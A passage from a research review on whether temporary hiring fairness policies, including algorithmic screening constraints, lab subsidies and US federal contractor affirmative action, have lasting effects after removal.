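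Each participant saw all three kinds of list in turn, and the same people shortlisted almost equally with one list and unequally with another. This suggests that the ranking steered their attention more than it changed their opinions. If so, the effect would probably disappear when a platform switched the ranking off. The ranking had little effect in tasks where participants read far down the list. The participants were not professional recruiters, who may well read further.

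Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who looked for candidates for 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters searched a database of CVs with names, photographs and gender hidden, and could first look at candidates recommended by an algorithm. Neither the recruiters nor the algorithm worked under a fairness constraint.

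| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (its top recommendations) | 70% |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 81% |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first | 85% |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest result. The evidence is suggestive, because recruiters chose when to use the list and may have skipped it for particular kinds of job. Jobindex also does not know whom employers hired, so the figures describe whom recruiters contacted. The mix of vacancies could explain part of women's lower rate, but men also had the advantage within 85 per cent of job categories.

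Kaya and Bogers suggest that Jobindex's algorithm may have learned its preference for men from the years before September 2021, when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, the bias persisted after that information was hidden, and a fairer pattern of selection might persist in the same way. The algorithm's top recommendations also became slightly fairer over the 27 months, although nobody retrained it, most likely because the mix of people in the database changed. Feedback models try to describe this kind of change, but there is no evidence that Jobindex's own decisions caused it.

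### When many employers use the same screening model

Several feedback models treat all employers as one, an assumption that shared screening software makes more realistic. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* covers 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and the vendor reused their results for any other application within 330 days. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4 per cent every time, more than chance would produce. Applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, these people's prospects depend heavily on T10 and T00, because rejection by one employer makes rejection by the next more likely.

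A vendor could introduce a fairness constraint at all its clients at once and withdraw it just as quickly. But a model that satisfies the constraint in training may not satisfy it among real applicants. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from its software, which satisfied the four-fifths rule overall by recommending 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants. Yet about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the software failed the rule. One possible reason is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from those in the training data.

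Pymetrics's training method also suggests how a temporary rule might have a lasting effect. The company trained each client's model to recognise people who resembled at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role. If an employer hired more members of group B under a rule, those examples would change, and later models might keep recommending similar people after the rule ended. None of these studies tests this or follows hiring after a platform or vendor switched off a fairness constraint.

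## Laboratory experiments that impose a policy and then remove it

In the laboratory, economists can make two groups identical, introduce a hiring policy, withdraw it on schedule and ask participants throughout what they expect. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) ran such an experiment in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, with participants acting as both workers and employers.

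### A hiring game in four stages

The experiment took place at the University of California, Irvine, with 268 participants in 15 sessions of about an hour. Half played firms and half played workers, and each worker had a fixed colour, green or purple. In every round a computer paired each firm with a random worker. The worker decided whether to pay for training while the firm, seeing only the worker's colour, decided whether to hire. When training cost 200 tokens, each worth one cent, the payoffs were as follows.

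| | Firm hires | Firm does not hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker trains | worker 1,600, firm 1,600 | worker 800, firm 1,200 |
| Worker does not train | worker 1,400, firm 400 | worker 1,200, firm 1,200 |

Training pays if the worker expects at least a two-thirds chance of being hired, and hiring pays if the firm expects at least a two-thirds chance that the worker has trained. If firms expect green workers to train and purple workers not to, both groups have reason to behave as expected, as in Arrow's theory.

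Each session had four stages:

- For ten rounds, training cost green workers 200 tokens and purple workers 600, a price at which it never pays.
- For the next ten rounds, it cost everyone 200.
- Firms then received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired, trained or not. It was 200 tokens for 10 rounds in some sessions, 900 for 10 rounds in others, and 200 for 20 rounds in the rest.
- The subsidy stopped, and ten more rounds followed under the rules of the second stage.

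With a subsidy of 200, a firm needs to expect only half of purple workers to train for hiring them to be profitable. With a subsidy of 900, hiring them is profitable even if none of them train. The subsidy was a weaker policy than statistical parity, although Dianat and colleagues argue that, like quotas, it gives employers a reason to hire and workers a better chance of getting a job.

### Hiring before, during and after the subsidy

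As intended, firms in the first stage hired between 84 and 91 per cent of the green workers they met and between 10 and 17 per cent of the purple ones. Once training cost everybody the same, purple workers did much better but did not catch up with green workers.

| Subsidy | Workers | Hired before | Hired during | Hired after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 for 10 rounds | Purple | 52% | 70% | 42% |
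| | Green | 89% | 73% | 72% |
| 900 for 10 rounds | Purple | 54% | 86% | 52% |
| | Green | 90% | 72% | 78% |
| 200 for 20 rounds | Purple | 63% | 85% | 63% |
| | Green | 83% | 69% | 71% |

Purple workers did not end up with more jobs than they had before the subsidy in any of the three versions, and after the smallest intervention they had fewer. The gap between the colours still narrowed in all three, because firms had started to hire fewer green workers. The payoffs do not explain this fall in green hiring. About three-quarters of green workers were still training during the subsidy, so hiring one earned a firm about 1,300 tokens on average, compared with 1,200 for leaving the job empty.

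Every session included a subsidy, which weakens the comparison. No group continued under equal costs for another 20 or 30 rounds, so the experiment cannot show how purple hiring would have changed without any policy. It might have risen gradually as the effects of the first stage faded. The second stage was also some way from the theory's discriminatory steady state, in which no purple worker trains or gets a job, since only 8 of the 67 purple workers never trained. Still, Dianat and colleagues reach the same conclusions when they use only the last five rounds of each stage, after participants had some time to adjust.

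### Beliefs that moved less than hiring

In each round, participants also estimated how likely the other person was to hire or train, and they earned more if they were accurate. Firms' opinion of purple workers jumped when training costs became equal, then stayed fairly flat, rising only slightly during the subsidy.

A subsidy can change hiring a lot without changing what employers believe about workers. A firm that expects 55 per cent of purple workers to train would earn 1,060 tokens on average by hiring one, less than it would earn by leaving the job empty. A subsidy of 200 tokens raises the average to 1,260, so the firm hires. When the subsidy ends, the firm still expects 55 per cent to train, so it stops hiring them.

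Dianat and colleagues used the beliefs that firms reported during the subsidy to calculate how often those beliefs would have justified hiring a purple worker without it. They would have done so 42 per cent of the time under the small subsidy, 47 per cent under the large one and 67 per cent under the long one. When the subsidies ended, firms hired 42, 52 and 63 per cent of purple workers, respectively. That match is the best evidence that slow-changing beliefs caused the reversion. There was no sign that firms had come to dislike purple workers, since those that acted against their own stated beliefs hired purple workers at least as often as green ones.

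Firms had reason to remain doubtful about purple workers. Their screens showed each colour's average training rate since the first round of the session, including the ten rounds in which purple workers could not profit from training. The published rates imply that the purple average when the subsidy ended was about 41 per cent after the small subsidy, 47 per cent after the large one and 64 per cent after the long one, all below the two-thirds that firms needed. Firms were more optimistic about purple workers than these averages suggested. They also had little experience of their own, since a firm met about five purple workers during a ten-round subsidy.

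Slow beliefs are needed mainly to explain the result under the long subsidy. Under the small subsidy, 65 per cent of purple workers trained. At that rate, even a perfectly informed firm would have lost a little by hiring them without the subsidy, so the market had not passed its tipping point and reversion was to be expected anyway. The large subsidy raised training to 69 per cent, barely past the tipping point. Only under the long subsidy were workers and firms both well past it, with 88 per cent of purple workers training and firms hiring 85 per cent of them.

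By the same arithmetic, if firms had relied only on the displayed average, purple workers training at a rate of 88 per cent would have needed about 25 rounds to raise it to two-thirds. With a weaker response of 69 per cent, they would have needed more than 200 rounds, and at 65 per cent the average would never have reached two-thirds.

Dianat and colleagues find the 900-token version especially informative because it mirrors the first stage. The disadvantage created by ten rounds in which purple workers had no reason to train persisted after ten rounds in which firms had every reason to hire them. But the first stage acted directly on purple workers' training, which firms later doubted, whereas the subsidy acted on firms, and purple workers had to trust that firms would respond to it. They did not train nearly a third of the time, although firms were hiring 86 per cent of them. Paying purple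 workers more than 400 tokens to train would have made training worthwhile whatever firms did. Nobody ran that version, which would have been a closer test of whether the damage can be undone.

Employers outside the laboratory may change their minds even more slowly, because race carries associations that the colours purple and green do not. In *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022), employers received accurate information about the productivity of Black and White workers, and their response depended on their implicit biases.

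### Did the longer subsidy last better?

Dianat and colleagues conclude that the effects of longer policies last somewhat longer. The hiring gap was 20 percentage points before the subsidy. After 20 rounds of subsidy, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Firms hired 63 per cent of purple workers both before and after the subsidy. The hiring gap narrowed only because green workers' hiring rate fell from 83 to 71 per cent. This raised the purple rate from 76 to 89 per cent of the green rate, so these firms would have gone from failing the American four-fifths rule to passing it. The gap in training widened from 8 to 13 percentage points, as the share of purple workers who trained fell from 75 to 67 per cent.

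Discrimination was also weaker from the start in the sessions with the long subsidy. Before any subsidy, 75 per cent of purple workers in these sessions trained, against 50 and 58 per cent in the other two versions, so hiring them was already profitable. Because people in these sessions were already behaving better, it is hard to accept another suggestion by Dianat and colleagues, that they behaved better from the first subsidised round because they knew the subsidy would last. Dianat and colleagues' conclusions hold when they drop the three sessions with the least discrimination, but two of those had the long subsidy, so only three sessions with it remain.

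A subsidy's duration may well matter, but the experiment gives only weak evidence that it does. Purple hiring fell 10 points below its starting level after the small short subsidy but not after the long one, and firms reported more favourable beliefs after the long one. The experiment gives no evidence that a longer subsidy produced a lasting rise in purple employment.

### Workers facing a computerised employer

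Feltovich and colleagues had already tested the removal of a quota in a laboratory experiment based on the three-score version of Coate and Loury's model. Ninety students at Deakin University in Melbourne played workers from the disadvantaged group, 30 each in the benign, patronizing and worsening cases. A computer played the employers and the other group. The better job paid 100 points more than the routine one, and in each round a student drew a training cost between 0 and 100 and decided whether to pay it. Students played ten rounds without a quota, fifteen with one and ten after its removal. The instructions mentioned neither groups nor quotas, so students could notice only a change in their chances of getting the better job.

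| Case | Share who trained | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Predicted | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| | All rounds | 45.0% | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| | Last three rounds | 43.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Patronizing | Predicted | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| | All rounds | 41.0% | 35.6% | 31.0% |
| | Last three rounds | 31.1% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Worsening | Predicted | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| | All rounds | 59.0% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
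| | Last three rounds | 63.3% | 37.8% | 50.0% |

Students trained more than the theory predicts in every stage of every case. In the benign case, average training rose when the quota began and stayed roughly level after it ended, as predicted, but it rose by 6 points instead of 30. Even that difference was gone by the last rounds of each stage, so the gain was too small for its persistence after the quota to mean much. In the patronizing case, training fell when the quota began, although the theory predicts a rise, and fell again when it ended. Only in the worsening case were both changes in the predicted direction and of a reasonable size.

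Feltovich and colleagues describe the directions of these effects differently. They report that the quota raised training in the benign and patronizing cases and had no effect in the worsening case, while removing it raised training temporarily in the patronizing case and more lastingly in the worsening case. The disagreement comes from how they treat trends. Training tended to decline within a stage, so their preferred regression gives each stage its own trend and compares training after a policy change with what it would have been if the previous trend had continued.

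In the patronizing case, this estimate relies heavily on extrapolating a trend from ten rounds of data. The published coefficients imply that without a quota, training would have kept falling from about 30 per cent to roughly 7 per cent by the round in which the quota ended. The observed rate was 27 per cent, a large gain over that projection. The projection could be right, since the theory predicts 10 per cent, but nobody observed it. A simpler regression without trends finds no detectable effect of introducing or removing the quota in either the benign or the patronizing case.

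The trend adjustment is least convincing in the worsening case, where it attributes the whole fall in training from 59 to 46 per cent to a general decline and so shows no effect of the quota. Training had not been declining before the quota. It stood at 63 per cent in the last three rounds before the quota, above the average for that stage, though this figure is rough because it rests on only 90 decisions (30 students in each round). The simpler regression shows a clear drop under the quota, and the raw averages seem the better guide here. They support Coate and Loury's warning that a quota can discourage the people it is meant to help. The recovery after removal is less certain, since it is significant in the regression with trends but just short of significance in the simpler one.

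Feltovich and colleagues suspect that the students trained so much because of a Hawthorne effect, in which people try harder because something around them has changed or because someone is watching. Training rose at first after five of the six policy changes and then tended to fall back. An earlier experiment on the same model, which introduced a quota but did not remove it, also found excess training. In *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) easily reproduced most features of the benign equilibrium but could not reproduce the patronizing one. In the working-paper version, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, they blamed a certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to a sure outcome. Under the quota in this model, an untrained worker has a good chance of getting the better job, and training makes it certain.

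If real workers also train more than is in their interest, patronizing equilibria may be rarer than the theory suggests. In the first stage of the benign and patronizing cases, the computer treated workers as if a tenth of them had trained, when more than 40 per cent had. A human employer might have noticed and relaxed its standard without any quota. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that such over-training could weaken a stereotype that the theory predicts will persist. Their experiment cannot test this, because the employers' beliefs were programmed. It shows how workers respond to a quota and its removal, whereas the reversion that Dianat and colleagues found came largely from employers' beliefs.

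### When a guaranteed job encourages training and when it does not

The two designs also differ in how a secure prospect of a job affects a worker's incentive to train. In the experiment by Dianat and colleagues, a trained employee earns more than an untrained one in the same job. A worker who is certain to be hired gains 200 tokens by training, while one who is certain to be rejected loses 400. A more generous policy therefore gives workers a stronger incentive to train.

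In the experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, as in Coate and Loury's model, the better job pays the same to everyone who gets it, and training only improves the chance of getting it. In the worsening case, the quota's full predicted effect is to cut the value of training from 40 points to 20, so a student who draws a training cost of 30 points would train before the quota but not under it.

Which design is closer to a real programme probably depends on how the job pays. If skill still affects earnings or promotion after hiring, guaranteed access should do little to discourage training. If pay follows a fixed scale and the main reward is getting the job, that discouragement is more plausible. In the first experiment, training fell when the subsidy stopped because purple workers again expected rejection. In the worsening case, it rose because the better job was no longer nearly guaranteed,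 so a rise in skills after repeal does not show that employment has held up.

### Other experiments with removal

Two later experiments removed a policy from a competition that involved no employers, so employers' beliefs played no part in the results. Banerjee, Gupta and Villeval (2017), in *The spillover effects of affirmative action on competitiveness and unethical behavior*, studied members of different castes in India. Affirmative action made members of the disadvantaged castes more confident of winning and more willing to compete. Neither effect remained after it was withdrawn, so the policy did not give people a lasting habit of putting themselves forward. Discrimination by the dominant castes also did not worsen significantly, except among people who learned that they had lost the earlier competition.

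Chowdhury, Danilov and Kocher (2023), in *The Lifecycle of Affirmative Action Policies and Its Effect on Effort*, set stronger and weaker performers against each other in a task that took real effort, and allowed them to sabotage their opponents. The policy either gave the weaker player a head start or handicapped the stronger one. In the standard theory, evening up a contest makes both players work harder and sabotage more, and removing the policy puts everything back as it was. Neither prediction held. Effort did not rise significantly when the policy came in. When it was removed, the stronger players worked harder and both sides sabotaged more. (The authors call theirs the first experiment to study introduction and removal systematically, although Feltovich and colleagues had done both ten years earlier.)

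Their most interesting result is that the policy did lead weaker players to work harder, and made outcomes more equal, when players had competed under it from the beginning. The experiments in Irvine and Melbourne introduced the policy to people who had already spent a stage or two under the old conditions. A rule that governs entry to the labour market, as in Hu and Chen's model, would apply to a new generation with no experience of those conditions.

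Employers may also give less weight afterwards to a record earned under a policy. In *A Hidden Cost of Affirmative Action*, women first competed to qualify, some with the help of affirmative action, and employers then decided whom to hire. Qualified women were significantly less likely to get a job if they had qualified under the policy. Employers' doubts about their ability accounted for more than 56 per cent of the difference. Women as a whole still benefited, because the policy brought more of them into the competition. But the result suggests a difficulty for any programme that relies on early recruits to change minds, since employers may discount the successes it produces.

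### What an hour-long session leaves out

At the end of each round in Dianat and colleagues' Irvine experiment, a firm learned whether its worker had trained, even if it had turned that worker away. Real employers rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have performed, which lets mistaken opinions persist in Komiyama and Noda's model. The experiment therefore excludes one of the main ways a temporary policy could have a lasting effect, although opinions still changed strikingly little given how much information was available.

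Firms also met a new anonymous worker in every round. Workers therefore could not build up a record and be judged on it, as they can in the second of Hu and Chen's two markets, and no manager came to know a purple colleague. Dianat and colleagues accept that this kind of first-hand experience might shift beliefs that statistics on a screen do not. Firms also had no test to improve and no recruiters to train, so they could not learn to select better, which is the mechanism Miller credits for the lasting gains at federal contractors.

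The same workers took part in every round, so those who had faced a training cost of 600 tokens were judging, half an hour later, whether firms would now treat them fairly. In a real labour market, many of them would have retired and been replaced by others, perhaps with better schooling paid for by parents whom the policy had helped into work. The experiments' rounds also cannot be converted into years. Twenty rounds was a long subsidy for the session, but it gave each firm only about ten meetings with purple workers. A large employer might interview more people from a minority group in a week.

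## US federal contractors before, during and after regulation

For almost sixty years, Executive Order 11246 required companies that sold goods or services to the US government to practise affirmative action. Each year, thousands of workplaces came under the order or left it as their owners won or lost contracts, so researchers can follow real employers before, during and after regulation, for far longer than a laboratory session lasts.

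### What the order required

President Johnson issued Executive Order 11246 in September 1965. It barred contractors from discriminating by race, creed, colour or national origin, and required them to take active steps towards equal opportunity. An amendment added sex in 1967. The more demanding duties applied to companies with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000. According to the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), the government set the $50,000 threshold in 1968 and never raised it for inflation. Covered companies employed between a fifth and a quarter of American workers.

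Such a company had to write an affirmative action plan for each of its establishments, even those that did no work on the contract, and update it every year. The plan compared the share of women and minorities in each group of jobs with their share of the qualified people the employer could reasonably recruit. If 18 per cent of qualified machinists in the area belonged to minorities but only 10 per cent of a plant's machinists did, the company had to set a goal of at least 18 per cent, with a timetable and practical steps, and make a "good faith" effort to reach it. The economist Jonathan Leonard found that contractors in the 1970s rarely met their goals, although those that set higher ones tended to make larger gains. For construction firms, the government set the goals, including one for women to work 6.9 per cent of the hours in each trade.

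The Labor Department's compliance office checked few of these plans. Miller counts 6,529 reviews in 2004, a peak year, which covered about 1 per cent of regulated establishments. Companies that had broken the rules usually signed an agreement to do better, and some paid compensation to workers. The harshest penalty was a ban from federal contracts. By 2001 the government had banned only 43 companies, out of more than 500,000 that had held contracts since 1972, and it later readmitted about 60 per cent of them. The order therefore constrained employers much less than statistical parity would, and any effect it had probably came more from the planning and the fear of a review than from punishment.

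### Growth before and after the contracts ended

Miller used the annual reports that larger private employers must file with the government on the race and sex of their staff. His main sample covers 1978 to 2004 and contains 36,030 establishments that won their first contract in those years and later stopped being contractors. About half were in retail.

His method, an event study, tracks how the Black share of employees changes around the year of an establishment's first contract. It removes permanent differences between establishments and changes common to a region in a given year. Establishments that never held a contract serve as the comparison group. The comparison is fair if the timing of a contract depends on what the government is buying, and not on whether the employer was about to hire more Black workers anyway. Before the first contract, the Black share followed the same path at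 future contractors as at establishments that never became contractors, which supports this assumption. After the first contract, the share at contractors grew by about 0.18 percentage points a year relative to non-contractors. After five years, the gain was between 0.8 and 0.9 points, in establishments where Black workers had made up 13.5 per cent of the staff.

Only about 35 per cent of the establishments were still contractors a year after their first contract began, so most were not regulated continuously for those five years. A brief spell under the order seems to have been enough to start a long rise. However, Miller notes that the records of contractor status probably contain some errors, which could make spells look shorter than they were.

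To see what happened when regulation stopped, Miller lined up the same establishments by the year they permanently stopped being contractors. The Black share rose by roughly another 0.8 points over the next five years, but the first row of the table shows that growth slowed. The other rows come from Miller's online appendix.

| Establishments | Yearly growth in Black share before the contract ended | Yearly growth afterwards |
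|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 0.32 points | 0.17 points |
| Up to six years between first contract and final exit | 0.21 points | 0.12 points |
| More than six years between them | 0.29 points | 0.23 points |
| Former contractors given made-up end dates | 0.22 points | 0.22 points |

Growth does not change at made-up end dates, so the slowdown in the first row was caused by leaving the order and was not just a natural levelling off. Growth slowed less at establishments that had been regulated for longer, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the difference.

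Miller describes growth after deregulation, at 0.17 points a year, as similar in pace to growth after first regulation, at 0.18. But the 0.18 figure mixes contract years with years after a contract had ended. When he estimated both changes together, using every available year, growth fell from 0.24 points a year under regulation to 0.08 afterwards. The gains did not reverse on either calculation, but how much they kept growing is less certain.

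In an analysis covering the twenty years after an establishment's first contract, the gain grows until the sixteenth year and then stays near 2.4 points. Some establishments were still contractors, and the margins of error are wide in the later years.

Five years after the first contract, the Black share had risen at every skill level, by about 0.8 points in middle-skilled jobs, such as sales and craft work, and by about 0.6 points in both high-skilled and low-skilled jobs. Miller reports similar results for Hispanic workers, but very little effect of the order on women's employment. Leonard had also found a negligible effect on women, and suggested that enforcement had prioritized minorities or that women's employment was already growing fast without the order.

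### Explanations other than the rule

Winning a contract can also lead a company to hire more workers or different kinds of workers, which might explain the rise in the Black share. Miller found that the share rose by almost as much within occupations, so a change in the mix of jobs cannot explain the result. Establishments also grew around the time of their first contract and shrank around the end of their last. If size explained the rise, the Black share should have fallen when the contract ended, but it did not.

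A contract might still have a lasting effect of its own. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, 2022) cites research on war contracts, which could affect the employment of disadvantaged groups before the order existed. The best evidence against this explanation comes from companies with a single site. They also won contracts, so if contracts alone raised the Black share, it should have risen there too. But Miller finds almost no effect at these companies, which reviewers were much less likely to inspect in the 1970s. The effect was 0.02 points a year, compared with 0.20 at companies with several sites.

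The hope of winning another contract does not seem to explain why companies kept hiring Black workers after a contract ended. The order gave them no such incentive, because the officials who awarded contracts did not enforce it and companies had no duty to comply between contracts. Managers may not have known that. But after four years without a contract, a former contractor had only about an 8 per cent chance of winning one in the following year, roughly the same as a company that had never had one. Former contractors were still raising the Black share of their workforce at that point, while companies with no contracting history were not.

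Alternatively, a company may have kept its new hiring practices because dropping them and restarting them under another contract would have been expensive. If so, the companies most likely to need the practices again should have maintained them best. Miller compared establishments that never regained a contract with 16,430 that eventually did, looking at the second group only in the years before they regained one. The Black share grew at a similar rate in both groups. This test works only if companies had some idea whether they would have another contract, which seems reasonable for a firm that had decided to give up government work.

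Miller could not rule out several other explanations. Managers who worked with more Black colleagues may have become less prejudiced or revised a mistaken opinion. Black employees may have told friends about vacancies, and Black applicants may have preferred workplaces where they would not be alone. Black managers may have hired more Black staff. The cost of dismissing people could also have preserved earlier gains but could not have produced further growth.

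Growth in the Black share of employees that continues for a decade or more fits better with hiring that keeps changing than with a single lasting change. Hiring would keep changing if, for example, each group of recruits referred the next. Suppose instead that a fifth of the staff leave each year, and the rule permanently raises the Black share of new hires by 2 points. The Black share of the whole workforce would then rise by 1.3 points in the first five years but only 0.4 in the next five, because fewer of the old staff would be left to replace. The rise would end sooner where staff leave faster, as they often do in shops. Miller's data cannot confirm that hiring kept changing, because the reports count employees but not new hires or departures.

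### An investment in better screening

Miller's most detailed explanation is that the order led employers to improve how they judged applicants. A company might train specialist recruiters, introduce job tests, or build links with schools and employment agencies. It pays for much of this only once, so it has little reason to undo the changes when the order no longer applies.

Miller's model starts from Phelps's theory, in which employers can read applicants from group B less accurately. It adds a second test that the employer can buy, equally informative about everyone. The reliability of the employer's prediction for a group becomes

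reliability = (h + k) / (h + k + t)

where h is the precision of what the employer can already see about that group, k is the precision of the new test, and t is larger when skill varies less from person to person. Take t = 1, with h = 4 for group W and h = 1 for group B. Without the test, reliability is 0.8 for W and 0.5 for B. A test with k = 4 raises these to 0.89 and 0.83, so the group that employers could read poorly gains much more.

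Suppose the two groups have the same average skill and 1,000 applicants each, and the employer has 200 places. Without the test, it hires 126 people from group W and 74 from group B. With the test, it hires 104 from group W and 96 from group B, with no rule in force and no lower standard for anyone.

Miller proves that an equal-hiring rule makes the test more valuable, because the employer must hire more people from the group whose skill it judges less accurately. The effect may be small. If skill averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the test in this example raises the average skill of recruits by about 2.1 points without the rule and 2.2 points with it. The rule would then change the decision only of an employer that was already close to buying the test. The proof requires that group B be no more skilled on average than group W, and that employers initially judge group B's skill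 less accurately.

The supporting evidence is indirect. Miller cites a survey by Harry Holzer and David Neumark, which found that employers practising affirmative action used more screening methods than similar employers that did not, especially formal ones such as tests and credential checks. He also looks at employer size, because larger employers screen more thoroughly for reasons unrelated to race. A 10 per cent increase in an establishment's size is associated with a rise of about 0.06 percentage points in the Black share of workers within the same jobs. In a survey of four cities, the Black share rose with size where the hiring manager was White and fell with size where the manager was Black. The model predicts this pattern if managers can assess applicants of their own race more easily, whereas a general tendency for large firms to hire more Black workers would not produce it. But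 the survey included fewer than 200 establishments with Black hiring managers, and large employers differ from small ones in many ways besides screening.

None of these studies documents an employer adopting a screening method under the order and keeping it after a contract ended. Screening is plausibly part of the explanation, but this has not been established.

### Why earlier studies found smaller effects

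Leonard estimated that from 1974 to 1980 the order raised the yearly growth of Black men's employment at contractors by 0.84 per cent and of Black women's by 2.13 per cent, relative to other employers. He found that the effect vanished in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration cut back enforcement.

In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, Kurtulus (2015) followed more than 100,000 companies from 1973 to 2003. Becoming a contractor raised the share of Black women by only 0.041 percentage points and of Black men by 0.040, which together are about a tenth of Miller's figure. The share of Native American workers also rose slightly. The share of White women fell by 0.12 points and that of Hispanic men by 0.06, the latter conflicting with Miller's result for Hispanic workers. Like Leonard, Kurtulus found the fastest growth in the 1970s and early 1980s.

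Miller argues that such estimates are too low because they compare employers that currently have contracts with employers that currently do not. If the gains persist, many of the employers without contracts still show the effects of a past one. Suppose a company's workforce is 13.0 per cent Black for two years. The share rises to 13.2 and then 13.4 per cent during a two-year contract, and to 13.6, 13.8, 14.0 and 14.2 per cent in the four years after it ends. The average is 13.3 per cent in the contract years and 13.6 per cent in all the others, so the contract appears to have reduced Black employment. Comparing the average before the contract with the average for all the years after it began gives a gain of 0.7 percentage points.

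The distortion in real data is large. Miller applied a comparison like Kurtulus's to his own sample and got an effect of 0.05 points. When he compared establishments before and after their first contract, the effect was 0.39 points. The distortion probably grew over time, since each year added more former contractors to the comparison group. Part of the effect's apparent collapse in the 1980s could therefore be an artefact, and Miller does not find that the effect disappeared in that decade.

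Kurtulus also counted each company once, whatever its size, while Miller counted each establishment. Single-site companies, where Miller found almost no effect, made up over 70 per cent of the companies in his sample but only 13 per cent of the establishments.

Kurtulus checked whether the gains persisted in the year a company lost its contract and the year after. In those two years, the share of Black women was still 0.07 and 0.06 points higher than in other years without a contract. For Black men, the differences were 0.03 and 0.02 points and statistically insignificant. She concludes that companies did not reduce their share of Black men, but an insignificant difference is equally consistent with the whole gain having disappeared.

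### No detectable effect after 2000

The order seems to have lost its effect this century. Amano-Patiño and colleagues linked federal contracts to workers' job and pay histories in 19 states for 2001 to 2014. They used Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's event-study method, which compares each year's new contractors only with establishments that have not yet had a contract. Older regressions can also include establishments already affected by the policy in the comparison group, which can distort the result when an effect builds gradually.

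In 2023, Amano-Patiño and colleagues estimated the effect on the Black share of employees at no more than 0.1 percentage points. Even allowing for sampling error, that is at most about half of what Miller found. The estimate for new hires was higher, up to 0.4 points, but narrowly missed statistical significance. They found no effect on pay. Contractors just above the $50,000 threshold, which had to write plans, did no better than those below it, and a review by the compliance office did not raise an establishment's Black share either.

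The difference in period seems to matter more than the difference in method. Amano-Patiño and colleagues applied Miller's approach to the staffing reports and found a smaller effect than he did for 1990 to 2004 and no effect for 2001 to 2014. They did not have the reports from before 1990, so they could not apply the newer method to the years when the order may have worked best.

They blame poor compliance. The compliance office lost 28 per cent of its staff between 2001 and 2010, and the order had no effect even at companies that employed too few minority workers by the order's own standard. But inspectors were already reviewing only about 1 per cent of establishments in 2004, during the period Miller studied, so rare inspections alone do not explain the result well. In a later summary, Amano-Patiño and colleagues describe a gap between obeying the law as written and making changes that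 affect workers, which would explain why inspections achieved so little. Another possibility is that by 2001 most large companies had professional recruiters, with or without contracts, so regulation no longer led them to adopt anything new.

### Where the extra workers came from

Miller's results show what happened inside regulated establishments, but not whether more Black people had jobs overall, because the extra recruits may have come from other employers.

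Suppose a contractor and 20 other firms each have 1,000 employees, of whom 140 are Black. The contractor recruits 8 more Black workers, all from the other firms, which replace them with White workers. The contractor's Black share rises by 0.8 points, while the average share elsewhere falls by 0.04. An event study would estimate a gain of 0.84 points, very close to the contractor's true change, even though Black employment in the area had not changed. In the simulations by Dai and colleagues, the disadvantaged group similarly crowded into complying firms.

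Miller notes that an increase of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points in the Black share of the whole US workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and White Americans. This gives a sense of scale, but the order could have closed the gap only if it had covered every employer and the recruits would otherwise have been out of work.

The same limitation applies to training, which makes a temporary rule's effect last in the models of Coate and Loury and of Hu and Chen. People deciding whether to train consider all the employers who might hire them, so one local company winning a government contract makes little difference to them. Miller therefore attributes the persistence to changes within companies. Neither his findings nor the absence of any effect after 2000 properly tests those models, which describe the whole market. A proper test would compare total Black employment, pay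 and qualifications between places where contractors employed many people and places where they employed few.

### The end of the order

On 21 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 through Executive Order 14173. Faegre Drinker's *President Trump Revokes Executive Order 11246* (2025) explains that contractors could continue to follow the old rules for 90 days, but the compliance office had to stop enforcing them immediately. The office also had to stop allowing or encouraging contractors to balance their workforces by race or sex. In August 2026, the Department of Labor published a rule cancelling the old regulations, effective 26 October.

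The revocation ended the constraint for every contractor on the same day, so researchers can no longer compare companies that left the order at different times. They can still compare companies that held contracts in January 2025 with companies that did not. The annual staffing reports remain the main source of data, because a separate commission collects them and the Department of Labor's rule does not affect it. The government also asked contractors to describe how they had wound down their programmes, according to Fisher Phillips' *Trump Administration Asks Federal Contractors to Share Affirmative Action Wind Down Efforts*. These descriptions could show which recruitment practices companies kept, which cannot be learned from the staffing reports.

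Any result will be hard to interpret, because the government has turned against voluntary efforts as well as lifting the requirement. In Miller's data, only the requirement ended when a contract ran out. *Red Carded* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, voted to withdraw its guidance on how employers could lawfully take affirmative action. This new pressure could be responsible for any fall in the Black share of employees at former contractors. If the share holds steady, the gains may have lasted, or the order may have had no recent effect. A slowdown like the one Miller found, of about 0.15 percentage points a year, would also take several years to detect.

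## Places where quotas or preferences were withdrawn

From the 1970s, American courts set far stricter hiring rules for police departments than Executive Order 11246 did for contractors, and the court-ordered rules ended at different times in different cities. California and Northern Ireland each ended a policy for everyone at once, while India moves its reserved council seats from place to place. Researchers counted existing staff in some of these cases and new recruits or election winners in others, which explains much of why their results seem to disagree.

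### Court-ordered quotas in US police departments

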